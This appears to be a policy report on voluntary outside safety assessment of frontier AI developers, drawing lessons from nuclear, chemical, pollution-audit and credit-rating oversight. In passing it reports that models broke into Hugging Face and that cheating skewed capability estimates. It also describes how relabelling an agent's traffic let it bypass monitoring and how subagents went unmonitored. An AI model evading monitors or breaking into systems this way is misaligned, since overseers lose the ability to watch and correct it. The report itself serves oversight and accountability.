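Other industries had problems with lenient inspectors and reluctant volunteers before AI companies did, and researchers have measured some of the results. Voluntary inspection seems to have worked well in American nuclear power, where an operator with a bad report had to worry about how its insurers and the government would respond. It achieved little in the chemical industry, where companies faced almost no consequences for falling short. Pollution audits in India and credit ratings in the United States provide the best evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their inspectors.

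### Nuclear power: private inspections with a regulator behind them

After the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a presidential panel had recommended. They pay for it, and no law created it. By the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

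The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its inspection findings private and relies on chief executives' embarrassment in front of their peers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a mandatory meeting where chief executives discuss the inspections, and those with poorly performing plants must explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

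A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. In the three years before 2010 they ran more than 90% of the time, and industry officials gave INPO much of the credit. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably well run, but running time does not measure safety, and a lot else changed in those thirty years. There was also no comparison group, because every nuclear station took part. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this makes it hard to identify the effect of such programmes. The fullest evidence comes from Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other*, which treats INPO as a surprising success. This is an informed judgement based on well over a hundred interviews rather than a measurement of INPO's effect.

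INPO membership was also less voluntary than it looked. Devanney, a blogger who rates INPO far above the official regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, in effect made the plants insure one another, so each had a financial reason to care how the others were run.

The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mattered at least as much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of these cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had none of the legal powers that the Belfer Center team found missing among AI assessors, but it could call on a body that had them. An operator that ignored INPO's private advice therefore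 risked regulatory action, including a shutdown.

### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

The American chemical industry tried something similar with weaker backing. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it, but companies outside the association could ignore it.

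Members signed up to codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them, for example, to keep reducing waste, but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and reported its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

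King and Lenox tested whether this reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but so were companies that polluted more than similar companies. Joining proved nothing about a company's quality, unlike the disclosures in Grossman and Milgrom's theory, so it attracted companies that needed a better reputation.

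Members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. A stricter analysis of whether companies changed after joining or leaving found no significant difference. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Many members could therefore truthfully report large reductions, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably hadn't caused them.

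Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought this comparison too crude, because the companies that joined may have been the ones that found it hardest to cut pollution, and might have done even worse outside the programme. They therefore used facts about a company's other plants that could affect its decision to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For instance, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme as well. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and still found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, about as much as the industry normally cut in a year.

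The remedy was to have outsiders check the members. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, although accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

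These two results suggest that outside assessment is not enough. A likely explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without checking whether the system reduces pollution. The Illinois audit and the White House accord could fail in the same way. The chemical companies also still faced few consequences for a poor result. Certification provided only an impartial check. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes also have some outside power to discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

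*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) examined when promises to self-police led to better compliance among American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties. Frequent inspection therefore seems to help companies keep their promises, while threats may mainly lead companies to make them. This raises the question of how far the export controls of June 2026 influenced the AI companies that signed the White House accord.

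### Gujarat: the same auditors under different rules

The strongest evidence on how inspectors behave comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

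The audit rules included good safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet nobody trusted the audits. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $500 at the time) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

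*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested new rules in collaboration with the regulator. The study included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit. About half stayed under the existing system, and the rest were put under the new rules for two years.

| | Existing system | New rules |
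|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Almost none | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

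To measure false reporting, engineers from independent colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at plants in both groups. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers. The engineers found that only 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the engineers', fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

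The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them directly. Auditors who had been producing false reports were able to do the job properly once they had a reason to, so it is unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues think these plants cleaned up because an honest report was likely to bring a penalty.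 The regulator warned of closure or cut off power or water in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so its results don't show how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began. It also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors if it had gone on longer. A tentative estimate put the benefits at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at about $1,300.

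These audits were compulsory, but the law only required a factory to have one, and around 30% of the plants in each group still failed to submit a report in the first year. Auditors reported falsely because the factory chose them, paid them and could replace them next time. A company that volunteers for an assessment can usually choose and replace its assessor too, and can also cancel the assessment without breaking the law. Assessors in a voluntary system should therefore be at least as tempted to please the client.

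The fall in emissions in Gujarat would be harder to reproduce in a voluntary system, because it depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. A voluntary system might also lose members. Plants in Gujarat with randomly assigned auditors submitted reports about as often as the others, but a company that is free to leave might do so as soon as it is assigned a strict assessor.

### Credit ratings: when reputation was not enough

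The risk of losing their good name if caught may not be enough to make well-known assessors resist this temptation. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and before the financial crisis of 2008 the borrower usually paid for the rating. The few large agencies that dominated the market all depended on being believed, yet they gave top ratings to many mortgage-based investments that later failed.

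Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the hope of further business affected the ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. Staff who monitored existing ratings but didn't issue them judged these products more accurately than staff who dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

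In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree that borrowers would pay for ratings upfront. That makes it harder for a borrower to pay only if it likes the rating, but the borrower can still choose a different agency next time. Similarly, OpenAI says payment never depends on an assessor's findings, but that doesn't stop it from choosing a different assessor next time.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

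The lesson about choosing the inspector probably carries over best to AI because it depends little on the product. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure that the Gujarat auditors faced, but the companies still decide whether to invite it back. The Gujarat experiment changed payment and selection together, so it doesn't show how honest the auditors would have been if the factories had stopped paying them but still chosen them.

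Checking the assessors would be harder in AI. The engineers in Gujarat rechecked auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, typically about ten days later, and compared the results with a legal limit. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. Two honest assessors could disagree by that much, so a second measurement wouldn't show whether the first assessor had been lenient. Repeat checks would work better on plain facts, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all its AI agents.

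AI also changes much faster than a power station. An inspection every two years suits a reactor that runs for decades, but a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in those two years. Because audits can go out of date so quickly, Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments of slow-changing areas like governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of the rest. INPO's work on operating standards and staff training mostly concerns slow-changing areas, so its methods are better suited to assessing how an AI company runs itself than to testing each new model.

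The small number of companies helps in some ways, because one that stalled would be easy to spot. INPO had 26 nuclear utilities to watch, and only six companies signed the White House accord. But regulation had shielded the utilities from much of the competition between them, whereas AI developers compete fiercely for customers and staff.

The oil industry faced this difficulty after Deepwater Horizon. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that a presidential commission considered a body modelled on INPO, which might share its evaluations with insurers and government regulators. The commission's co-chairman said it would be in addition to strong federal regulation. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that drilling technology was more varied than nuclear technology, that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information,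 and that meetings between executives could raise antitrust concerns. All of these obstacles apply to AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem unlikely to question one another about their latest training runs as nuclear executives do about their reactors. An outside assessor avoids much of this problem because rivals needn't see the evidence, but chief executives then don't face embarrassment in front of their peers if they are careless about safety.

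AI companies may also depend less on one another than oil and nuclear companies do. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that the oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its "lowest-performing members", and notes that both oil and nuclear companies need government permission to operate. Someone frightened by an accident at one reactor probably doesn't want another company's reactor nearby either. But a business that loses faith in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, so one developer's accident may increase another's sales. A bad enough accident could change that, and the break-ins of July 2026 led six rivals to sign the accord. But American developers still don't need a general licence to release a model, so they have less to lose than a nuclear operator.

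Finally, outsiders might not find out if a voluntary programme for AI were failing. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care members with non-members because the law made thousands of chemical facilities report their emissions every year in the same form. Even with that data, it took about ten years for researchers to show that the programme was not making its members improve any faster. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they publish no comparable figures on the harm or near misses their models cause.

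## What would make voluntary assessment reliable without a legal requirement?

A voluntary assessment is most likely to break down when the assessor finds something unwelcome to the company. The company can then end the work, refuse the next request for records, delay the report or hire a more lenient assessor next time, and no law prevents this. But it can agree to give up some of these options before anyone knows what the assessor will find. Several groups proposed terms for such agreements in 2025 and 2026. The groups agree on much, but not on how long a company may withhold a finding while it fixes the problem. Little except concern for its reputation would hold a company to most of these terms.

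### The main proposals

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed terms, covering seven questions about an embedded assessment: what the assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms they work, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. They want assessors to stay continuously because companies change their models and monitoring too often for occasional visits. Assessors would also publish a detailed report at least every three months. Resident inspectors already work this way in other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two at every plant.

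On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's pledge, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who work for assessors. Under its five conditions, assessors should be independent of the company, report openly, and have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees. Each company should also host several assessors and not retaliate against them.

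OpenAI published its terms four days later. According to Constantin, it named four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles. One area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, built from specific, testable claims, that the company adequately manages the risks of some activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants them to attack its safeguards with grey-box access and to test its agents under realistic conditions. Under the principles, the developer gets time to fix faults before publication and can request redactions.

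*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower task of checking whether a company follows its own framework. It describes three levels of ambition. At the minimalist level, one of the Big Four accounting firms looks at public documents and organisation charts whenever the company chooses, and the public learns only that a review took place. A company could advertise this as an external review, so it might improve the company's image more than it improves safety. At the middle level, the accountants and an evaluation firm such as METR read internal procedures and interview staff every year, and the company publishes the overall result. At the comprehensive level, reviewers also examine technical systems, and the public gets a summary report.

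| | Charnock and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI | Homewood and colleagues, comprehensive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring and restriction of internal AI agents; model alignment | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices | Safety cases, safeguards, realistic tests | Compliance with the company's own framework |
| Access | Equal to staff who do similar work | Equal to highly privileged employees | Grey-box for safeguards; selected resources in the November pilots | Documents, interviews and technical systems |
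| Timing | Continuous | No set interval | From training onwards; pilots of weeks or months | Every 12 months |
| Publication | Detailed report at least quarterly | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | After the company has had time to fix faults | Public summary; details for key stakeholders |
| If the company falls short | Published plan; serious concerns go to the board | Direct contact with the board | In Transluce's pilot, executives and then a board committee | Company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |

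Homewood and colleagues expect the least openness but attach the most serious consequence to noncompliance, since a company has to postpone a release until it complies. This gives the company a strong reason to comply, but also to choose a reviewer who will find that it does.

### Contracts that are hard to end

If a company can cancel an assessment at any time, the assessor has to keep that in mind even if the company never threatens to do so. Anthropic's ongoing arrangement with METR still has this problem, because Anthropic can end it. A two-year contract that the company couldn't cancel would bind the company more firmly.

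A fixed term can run out before assessors finish their work. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in but needed six, which they got because OpenAI agreed to further visits. A less willing company could have held them to two days. Where continuous presence isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting assessors stay until they have completed an agreed set of tests, perhaps up to a time limit.

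A contract that firmly commits a company to assessment might run for two years and renew every year, so that at least one year always remains. The contract would list the few grounds for ending it early, such as a security breach by the assessor. If the company cancelled for any other reason, the assessor could publish its findings up to that point. No published arrangement appears to go this far.

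Contract law would enforce these terms only weakly. Courts rarely force unwilling parties to keep working together. They usually award money instead, and an unpaid assessor would have little loss to claim. A deposit that the company forfeits if it cancels early would help. Suppose, for illustration, that the deposit is $50 million and that cancelling would cost the company another $100 million through damage to its reputation. The company would then tolerate any finding that cost it less than $150 million, but a finding that delayed its best model by several months could easily cost more.

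### Freedom to choose the questions

A company can keep to the agreed dates and still restrict the assessor's work. Anthropic did this when it dropped METR's planned check on how the company divided its computing power. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from determining whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

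Assessors need some freedom because they don't know in advance where the faults are. In its March pilot, METR noticed that Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. By changing one setting, METR could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring. METR also found that nothing was monitoring subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts for parts of a task. If METR had only answered a questionnaire written by Anthropic, it probably wouldn't have been asked about these faults, because Anthropic didn't know about them.

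Charnock and colleagues propose that companies grant requests for relevant information by default and give the assessor a specific reason for any refusal. OpenAI has adopted part of this. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run, and Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. But access to staff and internal communications is still tightly limited. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories had asked for candid one-to-one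 conversations with relevant staff.

Proposals also differ on method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims, which fits well with OpenAI's safety cases. A precise claim is easier to test than a general impression of safety, but the company writes the claims, so it can leave out the subject it is most worried about. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to expand enough to find "unknown unknowns". A contract could combine the two approaches by reserving, say, a fifth of the assessor's time for questions that need no approval. Without a statute, the main sanction for refusing access is a published list of refusals.

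### Publication, redactions and time to fix faults

If a company can veto a report, readers can't tell whether silence means the assessor found nothing. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports, and Apollo Research and Transluce can each explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Earlier terms restricted companies less. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from an agreed description of the work and its terms. METR's report on four companies in early 2026 left out some context without marking each omission.

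A better contract would list the permitted grounds for redaction, set a deadline for requests, and have the assessor mark every gap and say whether it affects the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues recommend most of this. Under the exit clause they discuss, a company that blocked the findings would still have to disclose that the assessment took place, when, and why. Even with that disclosure, the clause is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that the public should get the findings and evidence.

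The proposals conflict most over whether companies should get time to fix what assessors find before it is published. OpenAI wants developers to have that time. The Forum's signatories accept only a time-limited redaction process to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. That process would presumably cover an unrepaired security flaw but not an embarrassing account of how managers ignored a warning. Charnock and colleagues take a middle position. The company sees the report first and the assessor can recommend a repair period, but reports still come out at least quarterly.

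Giving a company time to repair security flaws before publication makes sense, but without a deadline, a slow repair also delays the report. By the time it appears, the company may have replaced the model, and readers will learn about the flaws only after they are gone.

Software security offers a workable compromise. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes the details, whether or not a fix exists. In 2025 it also began announcing each report within about a week of making it, without the technical details. An AI assessor could likewise disclose immediately that it had found a serious weakness, and explain it after the fix or the deadline. Ninety days should be ample for simple faults. For example, Anthropic fixed the gap in its monitoring of subagents in less than 24 hours, though fixes that require retraining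 a model may take longer.

Combining the two timetables could still cause long delays. If a 90-day period ended just after a quarterly report came out, the finding would not be published until the next report, nearly six months after its discovery. The assessor therefore also needs the right to publish between regular reports.

### Money and ties

Charnock and colleagues and the AI Evaluator Forum agree that payment must not depend on the findings and that assessors should avoid other significant business with the company they assess. The Forum's signatories add that assessors need funding that would continue even after an unflattering report.

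Anthropic announced Accenture as an evaluator on the day the letter came out, but Accenture doesn't appear to meet the condition on other business. The condition also conflicts with the advice of Homewood and colleagues, who include a Big Four firm at all three levels. The Big Four have audit experience, but they also do business with AI companies. PwC became OpenAI's first reseller in 2024, and Deloitte said in 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

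A company could also buy its assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an assessor's owners have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. A contract could rule out a purchase for several years after the assessment. OpenAI's November protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should at least make some ties visible.

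A pooled fund would go further. Companies would pay into it, and its trustees would choose the assessor, much as the researchers did in the Gujarat experiment. A company could object to a particular person on security grounds but could not pick a friendlier organisation. The fund would have to cover computing as well as salaries. METR and Redwood Research sent only three people to OpenAI, but their AI-assisted analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost about $400,000.

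No such fund exists for frontier AI, as Anthropic acknowledged in September. The trustees would also have few assessors to choose from, so the same ones would keep returning to the same companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating individual staff or, if there are too few people to rotate, having colleagues who work outside the company review the findings.

### Several assessors in each company

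A single assessor may miss a fault or grow too close to the company. If two assessors each have a 40% chance of finding a hidden fault and search the same system independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The chance stays at 40% if the company gives them different systems, because only one of them examines the system with the fault.

OpenAI has four embedded assessors but expects them to divide the work by expertise. That improves coverage, but nobody checks whether Apollo Research or Transluce missed something in its own area. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want companies to let assessors explain where they disagree with one another and with employees. Assessors can find disagreements with one another only if some of their work overlaps. Overlap costs more and exposes more secrets, so it makes most sense for the most serious risks. Only the company's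 own promise, or a fund that pays for the second assessor, would keep the overlap in place.

### The company's reply and the route to the board

The Belfer Center study suggests that most published findings go unanswered. Charnock and colleagues propose making a named senior employee responsible for the response. The company would publish which recommendations it accepts, how and when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others. They don't specify how many days the company has to reply, but a contract could easily set a limit of 30. OpenAI gave reasons for its decisions on gpt-oss, although it hadn't promised to reply this way regularly. If the company doesn't respond, the assessor can list the open recommendations in its next report, provided the assessments continue.

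Serious concerns also need to reach people who can overrule the team under assessment. The White House accord and Transluce's agreement with OpenAI both provide a way to raise concerns with a board committee, but how much this helps depends on the directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company, points out that nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the for-profit company. These nine must weigh the foundation's mission against their duties to investors, although holding both roles may also make it easier for them to act on concerns.

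Ordinary company law gives directors some reason to act when an assessor escalates a concern to the board. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who consciously ignore clear warnings about a central risk. These cases are hard to win, but directors know that a written warning from an assessor would be evidence against them.

Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to be able to report concerns to the government when the board fails to act, though they concede that companies may not agree to this while assessment is voluntary. They don't specify how serious a concern would have to be. A contract could name the agency and a few triggers, such as evidence of a crime or a dangerous incident that the company has not reported. No published arrangement with an AI developer appears to include this. INPO used such a route when it showed its findings to the nuclear regulator.

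### Participation by all leading developers

Good assessment terms at two companies don't help much if a third skips assessment and uses the time saved to overtake them. Homewood and colleagues add that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have already released. Outside reviews would give these companies better evidence of what their rivals do.

A conditional promise could address companies' fear of going first. Its terms would take effect only once, for example, four of the six signatories of the White House accord had signed it. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter of embedded assessment, but so far only Anthropic and OpenAI have made agreements. A group promise also depends on members being willing to criticise or exclude a company that breaks it, and it wouldn't cover developers who never joined, including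 those in China.

### What could take the place of the law?

Insurers could charge more for a company without a recent assessment, or refuse to cover it. On a small scale, AIUC, whose co-founder Rajiv Dattani signed the Forum's letter, already combines insurance for AI agents with audits. But that mainly concerns businesses that sell or use agents. The worst accident at a frontier developer could exceed any policy, and insurers have little influence over a company they won't insure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims because insurers were reluctant to provide enough cover.

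Large customers already have some influence over AI companies' information security. Anthropic has outside certification for ISO 27001, a security standard that business customers often ask for, and OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. A bank could similarly demand a recent safety assessment, but it would probably care more about its own data and whether the model works than about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Customers also have no direct say over models that a company uses only internally.

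Governments can make assessment a condition of their contracts without imposing a general mandate. Under the FedRAMP programme, US agencies have for years required cloud services to pass security assessments, typically by accredited outsiders. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" also used federal contracts to influence how models behave. A similar clause could require an embedded assessment of dangerous abilities, but that remains an idea. The next administration could drop such a clause, and a developer could avoid it by giving up government business.

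Investors could make assessment a condition of funding, but there is no public sign that any leading developer's investors have done so, and they may prefer a quick release to a careful one. A stock market listing could also help, because securities law penalises false statements to investors about important risks. Anthropic has been preparing to go public, and OpenAI's restructuring opened the way for it to do the same. The companies' lawyers will presumably check claims about outside assessment more carefully once shareholders can sue over them.

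Industry bodies haven't made up for the lack of a legal requirement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessors "where appropriate" and lets developers choose the timing and depth. The Forum could suspend members that refuse an assessment, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had similar powers and didn't use them.

Assessors could set their own membership rules. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use AEF-1, which requires them to disclose their working conditions. If all the respected assessors refused to work below a common minimum, a company would have to accept it or hire someone with less credibility. Such a refusal would be hard to sustain. Transluce's chief executive signed the Forum's letter in September 2026, in a personal capacity, and in November Transluce accepted a pilot with less access and less freedom to publish than the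 letter asks for. Accepting was probably sensible, since a limited pilot can lead to a better one and Transluce published the pilot's limits. But as long as each assessor decides alone, a company can expect one of them to accept its terms.

Accreditation would let an outside body test assessors' competence and withdraw accreditation from careless ones. For frontier AI safety, this is still mostly a proposal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes plans for independent verification organisations that would certify models against particular claims or requirements. It warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". An accredited assessor with a narrow task could give a company a respectable certificate after examining very little.

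People who find problems also need protection. Under a safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. OpenAI has offered one through Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security flaws, and promised to credit the first person to report a flaw that leads to a change. The promise applies to vulnerability research, so it may not protect someone who studies whether a model deceives its users. Charnock and colleagues propose that each assessment contract include a safe harbour and preserve any right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but embedded assessors work for someone else, so the contract matters more for them.

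Laws against false claims may be the strongest existing substitute for a legal requirement, because they can make it risky to break a voluntary promise. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Illinois ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect in January 2027. These laws work best on specific statements, such as "METR can publish without our approval", because a vague one like "We give assessors deep access" is nearly impossible to disprove. Companies may respond by making vaguer promises, and they can usually withdraw a promise for the future without making their past statements false.

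An agreement with a public official can be firmer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that required the foundation to add a director from outside the company's board within a year. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Paul Christiano's appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The critics call this the bare minimum, but OpenAI kept a specific promise, with a deadline, to an official who could act against it. A similar agreement could require outside assessment. However, the attorney general had unusual influence then because OpenAI wanted the state not to oppose its restructuring.

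### The conditions applied to Transluce's pilot

Transluce's six-week assessment at OpenAI makes a good test because its terms are public.

| Condition | Transluce's terms | What OpenAI can still do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A contract that is hard to end | Six weeks; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details | Decline or narrow the 2027 assessment |
| Choice of questions | Review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Refuse a request, though Transluce will say so |
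| Publication | Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results on internal-only models | Request redactions of non-public information |
| Money and ties | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Choose a different assessor next time |
| Several assessors | Four in OpenAI's programme, with different tasks | Reduce the number in the next phase |
| Company's reply | No published duty to reply and no deadline | Leave the findings unanswered |
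| Escalation | Executives, then a board committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly | Take no action; the terms give Transluce no route to government |
| All leading developers | Not part of the agreement | Nothing; this depends on its rivals |

The pilot is strongest on disclosure. OpenAI could not stop Transluce from reporting refused requests, or withhold the unredacted findings from the board committee, without breaking the agreement, and Transluce could tell the public if it did.

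The things OpenAI can undo by itself mostly concern what happens after the six weeks: whether Transluce comes back, what it may examine, how many other assessors there are, and whether OpenAI acts on the findings. Transluce doesn't depend on OpenAI for income, but it does for the broader assessment it hopes to carry out in 2027, and it will be writing its first report while the two sides settle the details.

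## Would a legal requirement work better?

A statute could take away most of the choices that OpenAI kept in its agreement with Transluce. OpenAI would have to host next year's assessment, hand over the records that the law specified, and respond to the findings by a deadline. A mandate is clearly better at making unwilling companies take part, but the quality of the assessments depends on what legislators write and who enforces it. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and researchers who looked for the audit results found very few.

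### The case for a mandate

Third Way argues that AI companies "can walk away at any time" under a voluntary framework, and that Americans would not accept this for medicines or nuclear power. It wants a compulsory review of every frontier model before its release in the United States, with the power to block a model that fails. By the spring of 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to give CAISI, the government's testing centre, early access to their models. But The Next Web points out that CAISI could not compel them to disclose anything. A company that found a dangerous ability in its model could legally skip the test and release it.

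A law would also remove the disadvantage of being the only company to volunteer, because rivals would have to bear the same cost and delay. It would survive a change of management too, since a new chief executive can quickly cancel an assessor's contract or rewrite a safety framework, but only a legislature can repeal a statute. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii doubted that even the current managers would resist pressure from investors. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he asked whether companies approaching the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

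In September, groups including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute made a similar case to the Senate in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They want compulsory, independent audits and safety standards written by the government. Illinois has adopted only the audit requirement, and its auditors will check each company against a framework that the company wrote.

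When a review happens matters as much as whether the law requires it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested internally, so the review Third Way proposes, just before public release, would have come too late.

### The case for waiting

Industry groups raised many of the objections when they tried to stop the Illinois law, including that nobody could do the audits. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) quotes Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, who said that no company in the United States had accreditation to audit frontier models. Scott Weiser of the Secure AI Project answered that specialist AI evaluators and traditional audit firms could both do the work. Kudon was talking about accreditation and Weiser about competence, which a firm can have without being accredited. The Illinois law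 covers only a handful of very large developers, so it will need only a few audits a year. The shortage of auditors would matter much more if the law required months of embedded assessment at each developer.

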